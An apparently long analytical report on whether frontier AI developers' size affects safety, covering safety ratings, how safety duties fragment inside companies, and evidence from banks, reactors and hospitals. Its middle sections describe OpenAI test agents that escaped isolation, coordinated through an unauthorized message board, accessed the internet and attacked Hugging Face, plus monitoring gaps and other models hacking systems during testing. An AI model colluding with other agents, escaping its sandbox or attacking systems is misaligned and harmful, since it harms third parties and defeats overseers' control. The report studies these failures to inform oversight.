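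These four ratings overlap too much to count as independent tests. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, and the teams behind the transparency index and the White House study share two members. Unsurprisingly, the ratings mostly agree about the best-known developers. For the eight companies in both the safety index and the transparency index, the correlation (ρ) is 0.79. The transparency index shows a different relationship between size and rating mainly because it includes IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

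### What could mislead

Each of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey scored higher than any of the four that didn't, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58. One reason is that answering the survey is an indicator in the Information Sharing domain. The answers can also earn credit elsewhere in the index, as when Meta and Google DeepMind used the survey to give details of their whistleblowing policies. Another possible reason is that companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. xAI changed owners early in 2026, skipped the survey for the first time, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The index doesn't show how much of that fall came from those two events and how much from a real decline in xAI's practices.

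Responding to requests from raters takes staff time, which may favour larger companies. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to prepare a report on their own transparency. Only seven agreed, and one that refused said its team was too busy. After receiving their initial scores, companies could correct the record or disclose more, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average.

A related problem is that companies earn points for what they publish. Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks partly because a wider search might have favoured larger companies, which publish more. Removing the Information Sharing domain from the safety index and averaging the letter grades in the other five changes the order only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But this is a weak check on the effect of publishing, because several of the remaining domains also depend on documents that the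 companies wrote.

The Current Harms domain depends on them less, since it includes benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C- in this domain, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. So the leaders' advantage is smaller where reviewers could look at results. Meta's grade partly reflects incidents involving children, including a case where a jury ordered it to pay $375 million. A company with billions of users has more opportunities to cause such incidents, and journalists and lawyers have more reason to look for them.

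The scores might also reflect each developer's home country. The five American developers averaged 1.78, and the three Chinese companies and Mistral averaged 0.64. The same five American developers rank highest for computing power in the example above, so the comparison can't separate the effect of money from that of country. Among those five, ρ falls to 0.3. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not mark companies down just for working under different rules, but it can't know how well this worked.

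Founding purpose varies with size as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all began with founders who talked about the dangers of advanced AI, and they took the top three places. They may score well because they are rich, or because they hired people who cared about safety before they became rich. Meta is also rich but has a different history, and its score is half of Anthropic's. This suggests that founding purpose matters more than wealth, but one company is weak evidence.

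Very small developers are mostly missing from the ratings. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April 2026. A small company could get in only if its models were unusually good or if it represented a region, so the ratings of the nine companies chosen are weak evidence about a typical start-up with 20 employees. The safety frameworks study could score only companies that had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had promised one at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not published it. Counting each of them as a zero would make smaller developers look worse.

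Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could decline to sign that call for reasons unrelated to how carefully it tests its models.

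### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Businesses that use an open-weight model decide how to adapt it and can add the safety controls they need, so in Mistral's view, assessing only the developer misses much of the protection. Mistral also argued that letting "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe is risky, and that open models are a check on their power.

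The objection has some merit. One of the index's indicators is whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the parameters. A developer also can't monitor conversations on computers it doesn't control. If a hospital adds good safeguards to a Mistral model, Mistral gets no credit for them.

But this can explain only a small part of Mistral's score. The indicator on further training belongs to the Current Harms domain, and without that whole domain Mistral would still have four Fs and a D-. A company that gives its models away can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release and protect whistleblowers. Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish open-weight models, and both scored higher.

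The transparency index weakens the objection. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, and the top scorer, IBM, publishes its model's parameters. Mistral's 18 points were for Medium 3, which it did not release openly. But Stanford HAI warned that publishing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about training compute, risk assessment or how people use the model, and cited DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as examples.

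Mistral's point about customers adding their own controls also applies mainly to customers who want them. Someone who downloads a model to plan a cyberattack will leave them out. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, testing before release arguably matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

### Weakened pledges to pause

High scores can also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute found that the four highest-scoring companies in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

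Anthropic had committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. Under its revised policy, it would only consider a pause, depending partly on what they were doing. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta retreated from its own. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

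Conditional pledges are defensible because if a careful developer stops, a careless one may reach the dangerous capability first. A pledge that a company is likely to keep may also be more useful than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure. But if every developer's standards depend on everyone else's, one company that lowers its standards lets all the others do the same. More money doesn't solve this problem, because the pressure comes from competitors.

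Anthropic's first-place score of 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version, and Anthropic adopted a new one in February 2026. xAI's draft framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, but xAI removed them from the final version, published in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for hacking skills.

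A company's conduct can also be better than its written pledge. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after loosening its framework. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so neither those pauses nor the escapes that preceded them could affect OpenAI's score.

The rankings can change a lot between editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index in about seven months. In the transparency index, it fell from first to last among the six companies that appeared in both 2023 and 2025. Meta was very large throughout, so its size can't account for either change. Anyone relying on a developer's high score, such as a regulator deciding which developers to inspect less often, would need to check which version of the developer's policies the score was based on and whether the developer can change those policies without permission.

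## How responsibility for safety gets split inside a large company

In a large developer, different people train a model, test it, monitor it, respond to alarms and decide when to release it. All of them can do their jobs well while the company as a whole does something dangerous. This is easy to miss because the ratings give each developer a single score, as if it were one careful or careless person.

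Safety work at a large company can fail in four main ways. Warnings get lost between teams. Some dangers are not assigned to any of the units that share the safety work. Reorganizations break up teams that knew what to look for. Executives can overrule the people whose job is to object.

### More reviewers, longer chains

Suppose a tester notices a model behaving oddly. She tells her team leader, who tells the head of testing, who tells the security department, which tells a vice-president, who tells the executive in charge of the release. If each of these five handovers works 95% of the time, only about 77% of warnings (0.95⁵) reach the executive. With ten handovers, about 60% do.

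Warnings can also weaken as people pass them up the company. "The model got onto the internet and nobody knows how" may reach the executive as "a network issue during testing", and the formula would still count the warning as successfully delivered.

But a large company can also pay several people to check the same model. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of faults, together they catch about 94% (1 − 0.4³).

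Three reviewers together catch fewer faults if they share blind spots. Suppose all three use the same tests, which can't reveal 20% of faults, and each independently catches 75% of the rest. Each reviewer catches 60% of all faults (0.8 × 0.75), and together they catch 79% (0.8 × (1 − 0.25³)).

The two effects pull in opposite directions. If all the reviewers report through the same chain, the combined results are:

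| Developer | Faults that someone catches | Handovers | Faults that the decision-maker hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one reviewer | 60% | 1 | 57% |
| Large, three independent reviewers | 94% | 5 | 72% |
| Large, three reviewers with shared blind spots | 79% | 5 | 61% |
| The same, with a longer chain | 79% | 7 | 55% |

Size helps in the second row, barely helps in the third and hurts in the fourth. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a large company could fix much of the problem with little effort. Sending each warning by a second, separate route, also with five handovers, would raise the chance that it arrives from 77% to 95%.

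### Dangers that belong to no unit

Large developers usually divide safety work by skill. Researchers train and test models, product teams add safeguards for customers, security staff keep intruders out of the network, and lawyers work out what the company must document and disclose. Problems arise when a danger doesn't fit this division. If a model breaks out of a test, researchers may see a training problem and security staff may see an intrusion, while the product team's safeguards don't apply because no customer is involved.

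Responsibility can also be split between a developer and its parent company. The Future of Life Institute described a two-layered approach at Alibaba Cloud, in which one team works on the safety of the Qwen models and Alibaba has a separate security team. The institute counted this as a strength, and it may be one if the teams check each other's work, but it would be a weakness if each team assumed the other had done the checking.

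OpenAI has two rulebooks for severe risks. Its Preparedness Framework defines its own approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what regulators require. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the second document defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping two documents lets the company go further than the law does, but a lawyer and a safety researcher could reasonably disagree about whether the same event is serious.

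### Who knew what before the July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved both lost warnings and divided duties. It came out of hacking tests in which many copies of OpenAI's models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation were communicating through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

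Several groups inside OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the attack, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Leaders who later handled the July 5 response were unaware of the board |
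| June 27 | On-call staff | Suspicious network activity came from a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5–7 | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
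| July 19–20 | OpenAI's security staff | A new alert led back to the hacking tests | They stopped the tests and connected them to the breach |

Two groups had come across the message board before July 5, but the leaders in charge of the response that day didn't know it existed. The main attack on Hugging Face began six days later. Willison (2026) recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been canceled because the attacker had used them.

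Bad luck with handovers is a poor explanation. If two independent warnings each had a 77% chance of getting through, both would fail only about 5% of the time. In June the alert reached people who could respond, and they traced it to its source and decided the test could go on. The alert may have been easy to explain away because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

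The division of duties made the warnings more important, because the tests lacked protections that OpenAI used elsewhere. Its automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it gives customers. In a later experiment, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

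Leaving out some safeguards made sense because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without making the model less capable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors may do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

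OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Outside analysts at IANS were less ambivalent, writing in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that the technical report exposed significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

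Nearly everything known about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the evaluation group METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the events of May. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. The lapses OpenAI admitted are probably real, since it had little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but there may be others.

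### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reversed the default that had let the June test continue, so staff now need a reason to let a test run rather than a reason to stop it. Under the system it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go directly to the safety, security and research teams at once, which removes most of the handovers. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

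OpenAI also promised to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can halt a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Stopping the models responsible for the attack took some time. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they shut down another, little-used version from the same family. To stop a model, a company first has to know everywhere it is running, which gets harder as more teams make their own copies.

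OpenAI paused its research more than its business. Right after the incident, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the two-week training pause OpenAI announced in August.

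OpenAI's second pause, after the September escape, lasted until October 1. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which described how it had strengthened its test environments and resumed training.

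In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and public release. A model now has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff used a model widely, and the new review does roughly that.

OpenAI can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On June 27, staff chose not to stop the test, so the ability to stop it faster would not have helped, though the new presumption in favour of pausing might have.

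### Safety bodies that executives can overrule

How much a safety review restrains a company depends on who can overrule the review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several units, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leadership approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove one group's power to overrule another's decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the first version from 2023, argues that a group that can overrule the decision-makers is really the one deciding. It also objects that the framework treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way, and proposes that a risky release should need the consent of all four groups involved.

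Giving every group a veto stops more dangerous releases but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose each of the four groups would approve a dangerous release 40% of the time and block a safe one 10% of the time. If all four must agree and they judge independently, 2.6% of dangerous releases get through (0.4⁴), but 34% of safe releases are blocked (1 − 0.9⁴). A company could hardly work that way for routine updates, but blocking a third of safe releases could be reasonable for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

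Executives can also argue that somebody has to weigh safety against everything else a company does, and that people with a veto may become reluctant to use it. These are fair points, but they are stronger reasons to give executives the final say over ordinary products than over the most dangerous models. A company could let executives overrule its safety body only to require more caution.

The board committee is meant to guard against misuse of the override. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. But the committee can only do this if someone tells it about the concerns in time, which adds another handover. It is a weaker check if the executives it is supposed to oversee control what it hears.

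Outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, could halt a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement. A 2025 version of its safety framework named three councils that might review the response to a dangerous capability, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but did not settle this. The Future of Life Institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

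Google DeepMind may have clear internal rules that it hasn't published. If it has no such rules, an employee with an urgent warning might not know whom to call, and three councils could each wait for another to act. OpenAI's arrangement at least makes it possible to say who was responsible if leadership rejects a recommendation and something goes wrong.

### When reorganizations break up safety teams

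A safety team builds up knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which test results looked suspicious and which worries it never resolved. When a company disbands the team, its members go to different managers with different priorities. Unless someone assigns each unfinished task to a new owner, some of the work stops without anyone deciding to stop it. The company's promises to the team are also likely to lapse. After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, no team remained to ask for the computing power the company had pledged.

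Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, about seven after a reorganization in October 2022, and none after layoffs in 2023. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's principles, but former members of the ethics and society team said their job had been to show product designers how to apply such principles.

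Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products, The Information reported. This could have made the products safer, because reviewers who work beside the engineers hear about problems early and can fix them before launch. But reviewers in a product group are also less independent, because they answer to a manager whose main job is to ship the product.

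A reorganization is not by itself evidence that a company cares less about safety. It would help to know whether someone still has the budget and authority to continue the old team's work. Outsiders often can't find out, as the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team showed.

### Whether such accidents are normal

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether good organization can prevent accidents in complex systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

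Perrow thinks extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. Deciding who should be in charge is also hard, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and an organization can't easily have both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Even the most junior sailor on deck who saw a danger could suspend flights without asking a superior. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched the same operation.

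Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the Berkeley group's theory, since there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found many close calls, and the organizations involved often played them down instead of learning from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

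The July incident fits only half of Perrow's theory. Training runs, hacking tests and a shared internal service interacted in ways that OpenAI hadn't expected, but the events were not tightly coupled at first. More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorized internet access, on May 26, and the start of the main attack, on July 11. That was plenty of time for a person to stop the tests. Events moved fast only in the last few days, when agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several of its systems in under 13 hours.

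A rule like the Navy's could therefore have prevented the attack, if the people who saw the early signs had been willing to use it. OpenAI's new presumption in favour of pausing brings it closer to such a rule. But Perrow's worry may return, because OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. These models could react faster than people, but models built in similar ways may miss the same problems, like the three reviewers who used the same tests.

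Frontier developers also lack some of the conditions that made aircraft carriers reliable. The Navy had decades to learn how its equipment failed and didn't have to launch its planes before a competitor did, whereas a frontier developer replaces its models every few months.

### Whether small developers avoid the problem

A start-up with ten employees has few handovers and no separate departments, so someone who sees a model misbehave can tell the person running the test directly. But the start-up may have nobody whose job is to look for misbehaviour, and the person running the test may be the one who most wants it to succeed.

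xAI helps to separate these possibilities. Besides having no visible safety team, it has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold, nothing in xAI's published policy would settle what happened next. A company like this can't lose its safety team in a reorganization or overrule its safety body, but only because it doesn't seem to have either. Its chain of handovers might be short, but a short chain is useful only if someone notices the fault in the first place.

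xAI is an imperfect test, because it has enormous computing power and belongs to a large parent company. It shows that a developer can avoid fragmentation without becoming careful, but not that small developers usually do so. Z.ai is a better example of a small developer, and it reported having a safety centre and a round-the-clock emergency roster. But the Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel there. If one manager dismisses a warning, an employee may have no second route for it.

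Other developers besides OpenAI have had models break out. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). All three companies were testing models capable of hacking, but Meta is much larger than Anthropic, so the size of a company's bureaucracy can't fully explain these incidents.

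## What banks, power plants and hospitals show about size and safety

Three developers whose models broke out during testing are too few to show whether a company's size affects its safety. Banks, nuclear plants and hospitals offer far more data. *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) reports that in France alone, plant managers declared over 19,000 nuclear safety events to their regulator between 1997 and 2015.

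These industries also went through mergers, sales and deregulation that affected some organizations but not others. Researchers can treat such events as rough experiments and compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose reactors that get a new owner go from ten faults a year to six, while reactors that keep their owner go from ten to eight. Researchers would then attribute only two of the four fewer faults to the new owners. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales, which may be wrong if buyers pick plants that were already improving.

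### Profit incentives at nuclear plants

For decades, regulated utilities owned all US nuclear reactors. State regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investment, so a utility lost little when a reactor stood idle. Then many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices (Davis and Wolfram, 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

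In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales: there were fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, and workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Safety improved even though the sold reactors ran for more of the year, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong.

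The likely reason is that shutdowns had become expensive for the owner. Davis and Wolfram calculated in a 2011 draft of their paper that a typical two-reactor plant earns about $120,000 an hour. A week's shutdown would therefore cost about $20 million in sales, enough to pay for a lot of maintenance.

Hausman thinks this incentive works only if a strict regulator can close an unsafe plant. Otherwise an owner could keep running a faulty reactor and collect the money. The incentive is also too weak for the worst accidents, because the law limits how much an owner must pay for one. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs. An AI start-up about to run out of money is in a similar position.

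### Experience and specialization

The sales also concentrated ownership, and the three largest companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. In principle, a company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one to all the others. Davis and Wolfram found that operating performance rose by 10% after deregulation and consolidation, mainly because outages became shorter.

Comparing companies that ran different numbers of reactors, however, showed that consolidation explained very little of the gain. Emergency shutdowns became less common after the sales, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the data could not rule out a rise of up to about 5%. The case for large nuclear companies therefore rests more on a lack of visible harm than on any clear benefit from their size.

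Hospital mergers are a more direct test of what happens when a larger organization takes over a smaller one. The buyer might bring better methods, or it might bring bureaucracy and face less competition for patients. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 US hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that were not. By the third year after the purchase, the acquired hospitals had changed as follows relative to the others.

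| Measure | Relative change at acquired hospitals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ratings of their experience | Worse by 0.17 standard deviations, like a fall from the 50th to the 41st percentile | 0.07 to 0.26 worse |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Down 0.03 percentage points | Down 0.20 to up 0.14 |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | Down 0.10 percentage points | Down 0.53 to up 0.34 |
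| Use of specific recommended treatments | Better by 0.22 standard deviations, but nearly all of the gain came before the purchase | 0.05 to 0.38 better |

About 6.5% of patients at the comparison hospitals died within 30 days. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, acquisitions would have raised that death rate by only about a fiftieth, so they probably made little difference to survival on average. They also did not produce the clear improvement that supporters of mergers had predicted.

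Patients' experience kept getting worse for four years, which makes temporary disruption an unlikely cause. Another possible cause is that some acquired hospitals faced less competition. Patients notice rude staff and noisy wards but can't easily compare death rates, so competition may mainly protect the kinds of quality that patients can see. The decline also seemed to depend on the buyer. Most of it came from purchases by hospitals that already had poor ratings, while highly rated buyers brought no matching improvement. Beaulieu and colleagues treat this comparison of buyers as exploratory.

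### Complexity at large banks

Banks distinguish operational losses from losses on unpaid loans. Operational losses come from failed procedures, misconduct, broken systems or outside events, so they are the closest thing in banking to an AI developer's safety failures.

Curti, Frame and Mihov (2020), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, used confidential reports that 38 large US banking groups had filed with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The reports covered 299,673 losses of $20,000 or more between 2001 and 2016. A group with 1% more assets had about 1.2% more losses, so if L is a group's operational losses and A is its assets,

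L ∝ A^1.2

Doubling a bank's size would then multiply its losses by 2.3, a 15% increase per dollar of assets. The banks ranged from $50 billion to $2.5 trillion in assets. If the pattern held across that range, the largest would lose about 2.2 times as much per dollar of assets as the smallest.

About 80% of the money lost came from failures to meet obligations to clients, faulty products and bad business practices, while system failures and business disruption accounted for only 0.5%. Many of the biggest losses in the first group were legal settlements. Prosecutors may pursue a giant bank more eagerly than a mid-sized one, so some of the difference could reflect enforcement rather than conduct.

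The largest banks also found it harder to fix their problems. At the smaller banks in the sample, high losses tended to precede lower ones, but at the largest they tended to precede more losses. At Wells Fargo, for example, employees secretly opened more than two million accounts for customers to meet sales targets. In 2019, three years after the scandal broke, some workers told the *New York Times* that they were still under heavy pressure to sell.

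Curti and colleagues suggest two reasons why size might increase losses. Large banks are more complex, and they may take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them. Banks with more subsidiaries lost more per dollar, as did banks with closer ties to the rest of the financial system. But the largest banks tend to have both features, and the team tested each one in place of size, so the results can't show which is responsible.

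*Business Complexity and Risk Management* (Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of complexity. Between 1996 and 1999, US authorities lifted Depression-era limits on banks' securities and insurance business. Banks that had already expanded beyond ordinary banking were in the best position to take advantage. A 2016 draft of the paper compared these banks with others before the change (1994–1996) and after it (2000–2002). At the diversified banks, the number of publicly known operational failures per bank per year rose by about 0.24 more than at the others, where it hardly rose. The difference remained after controlling for bank size.

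Two findings count against the explanation that failures rose only because securities trading is riskier than lending. Failures rose more at banks that owned securities subsidiaries than at securities firms that the old limits had never covered. They also rose in the banks' traditional business, which suggests that managers supervised everything less well when they had more to supervise.

The problem was hard to see in the banks' accounts because returns on assets and market values improved at the diversified banks while their operational failures increased. Failures took about four years on average to turn into recorded losses, so the profits from expansion came well before the losses. The effect may also have been temporary. It seemed to fade after 2002, possibly because of new regulations or because the banks learned to manage their new businesses.

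Growth itself may also be a problem. *Haste Makes Waste*, by Frame, McLemore and Mihov, found that banks that grew faster had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, and its evidence from mergers suggested the same.

### What closer supervision changed

Comparing closely supervised banks with others is usually misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are large or in trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the map of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which dates from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $26 billion bank would therefore be the largest in the St Louis district but a minor one in New York.

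The largest banks in each district received about twice as many hours from supervisors as similar banks elsewhere. From 1991 to 2014, their share of bad loans was about 25% lower and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The difference in bad loans was only marginally significant, but it widened during downturns, when a bank's failure would do the most damage.

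The study doesn't show which of the supervisors' actions worked. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors' attention may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues who want quick profits. If so, outside oversight could also strengthen an AI developer's safety staff in arguments with executives.

The evidence from French nuclear plants is less encouraging. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers more likely to follow the rules on reporting incidents but did not make them take more care. The results may differ from those for banks because the Federal Reserve can fine a bank or restrict its growth, while overseers who can only watch and ask questions have less power over managers. The French result also means that a closely watched plant can look more dangerous than a neglected one simply because it reports more incidents.

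### Where the findings conflict

Reactors became safer as larger companies bought them, but larger and more diversified banks had more failures. One possible explanation is that the nuclear companies were buying more reactors, which they already knew how to run, while the banks were moving into unfamiliar businesses. Another is that a reactor's owner loses money the same day a fault shuts it down, while a bank can profit for years from selling customers products they didn't ask for.

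The largest banks receive the most attention from supervisors, yet they have the highest operational losses per dollar. Hirtle and colleagues can't explain this, because they had no similar banks to compare the very largest ones with and so left them out of their study. The largest bank they kept had just under $100 billion in assets. Supervisors may be better at spotting bad loans than misconduct, or the largest banks may be too complex for even a big team of supervisors to follow. Supervision may also reduce operational losses that would otherwise be even higher.

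*Bank Size and Systemic Risk* reports that large banks with more complex organizations create more risk for the financial system but are not individually riskier. This is compatible with the finding that complexity causes operational failures, because a bank can have more failures without being in danger of collapse if its other businesses cover the losses. Investors would then see a stable company even though its mistakes harmed customers. The same could be true of an AI developer with a rich parent company.

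### How far the findings carry over to AI

The bank studies could detect modest differences because they had many cases. It took nearly 300,000 recorded losses to establish that doubling a bank's size goes with 15% more losses per dollar. Frontier AI developers have disclosed only a handful of serious incidents, so even if large developers had twice the failure rate of small ones, outsiders probably couldn't tell.

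Researchers studying the older industries could also measure the same things for years. The hospital study used five survey questions that stayed the same from 2007 to 2016, and many reactors run for decades. A similar study of an AI merger would have to compare different models before and after the deal, probably with different tests.

US nuclear plants made their safety gains under a regulator that had inspectors on site and could shut a plant down. Frontier developers have no overseer with comparable experience, so the nuclear result can't support the idea that profit alone would make them careful. Developers also have a weaker financial incentive to prevent failures. A reactor with a serious fault stops earning money, but a model can misbehave inside the company without interrupting sales, as OpenAI's August pause showed.

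Evidence about catastrophes is the hardest to apply to AI. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors in operation. That is roughly one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 years of running a single reactor. The range is wide, but it is based on a record of real accidents, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The same study found that nuclear accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. Even in the nuclear industry, therefore, a fall in minor incidents, which is most of what Hausman could measure, is weak evidence about the worst case.

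The findings on complexity probably apply best to AI developers, because they depend on how much managers can keep track of rather than on the physics of reactors or the details of lending. They suggest that a developer will have more failures for a while after joining a conglomerate or adding several new businesses, including in work it used to do well. The findings on growth are a warning even for a fast-growing developer without a parent company, such as Anthropic.

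Banks may have learned to manage their new businesses within a few years. AI developers might do the same, but their technology changes much faster. Their failures might also take more or less time to surface than the banks' did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within weeks of the first warning signs, but weak security or a badly drafted contract can go unnoticed for much longer. If such mistakes took as long to surface as the banks' did, those that developers made while growing in 2026 would typically appear around 2030.

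## What outside overseers can see and enforce

The Federal Reserve's supervisors can demand a bank's records and restrict its growth. Nobody has the same standing at a frontier developer. Some people conclude that size defeats oversight, and their argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders see only what a developer chooses to show them.
2. They lack the staff and computing power to check it.
3. Governments depend on the largest developers.
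4. Penalties are therefore too weak to matter or too costly to use.

A developer with ten employees can keep secrets too, so secrecy alone doesn't show that larger developers are harder to oversee. That argument holds only if growth makes secrets harder to uncover or penalties harder to apply.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders got an unusually close look at a frontier developer when METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

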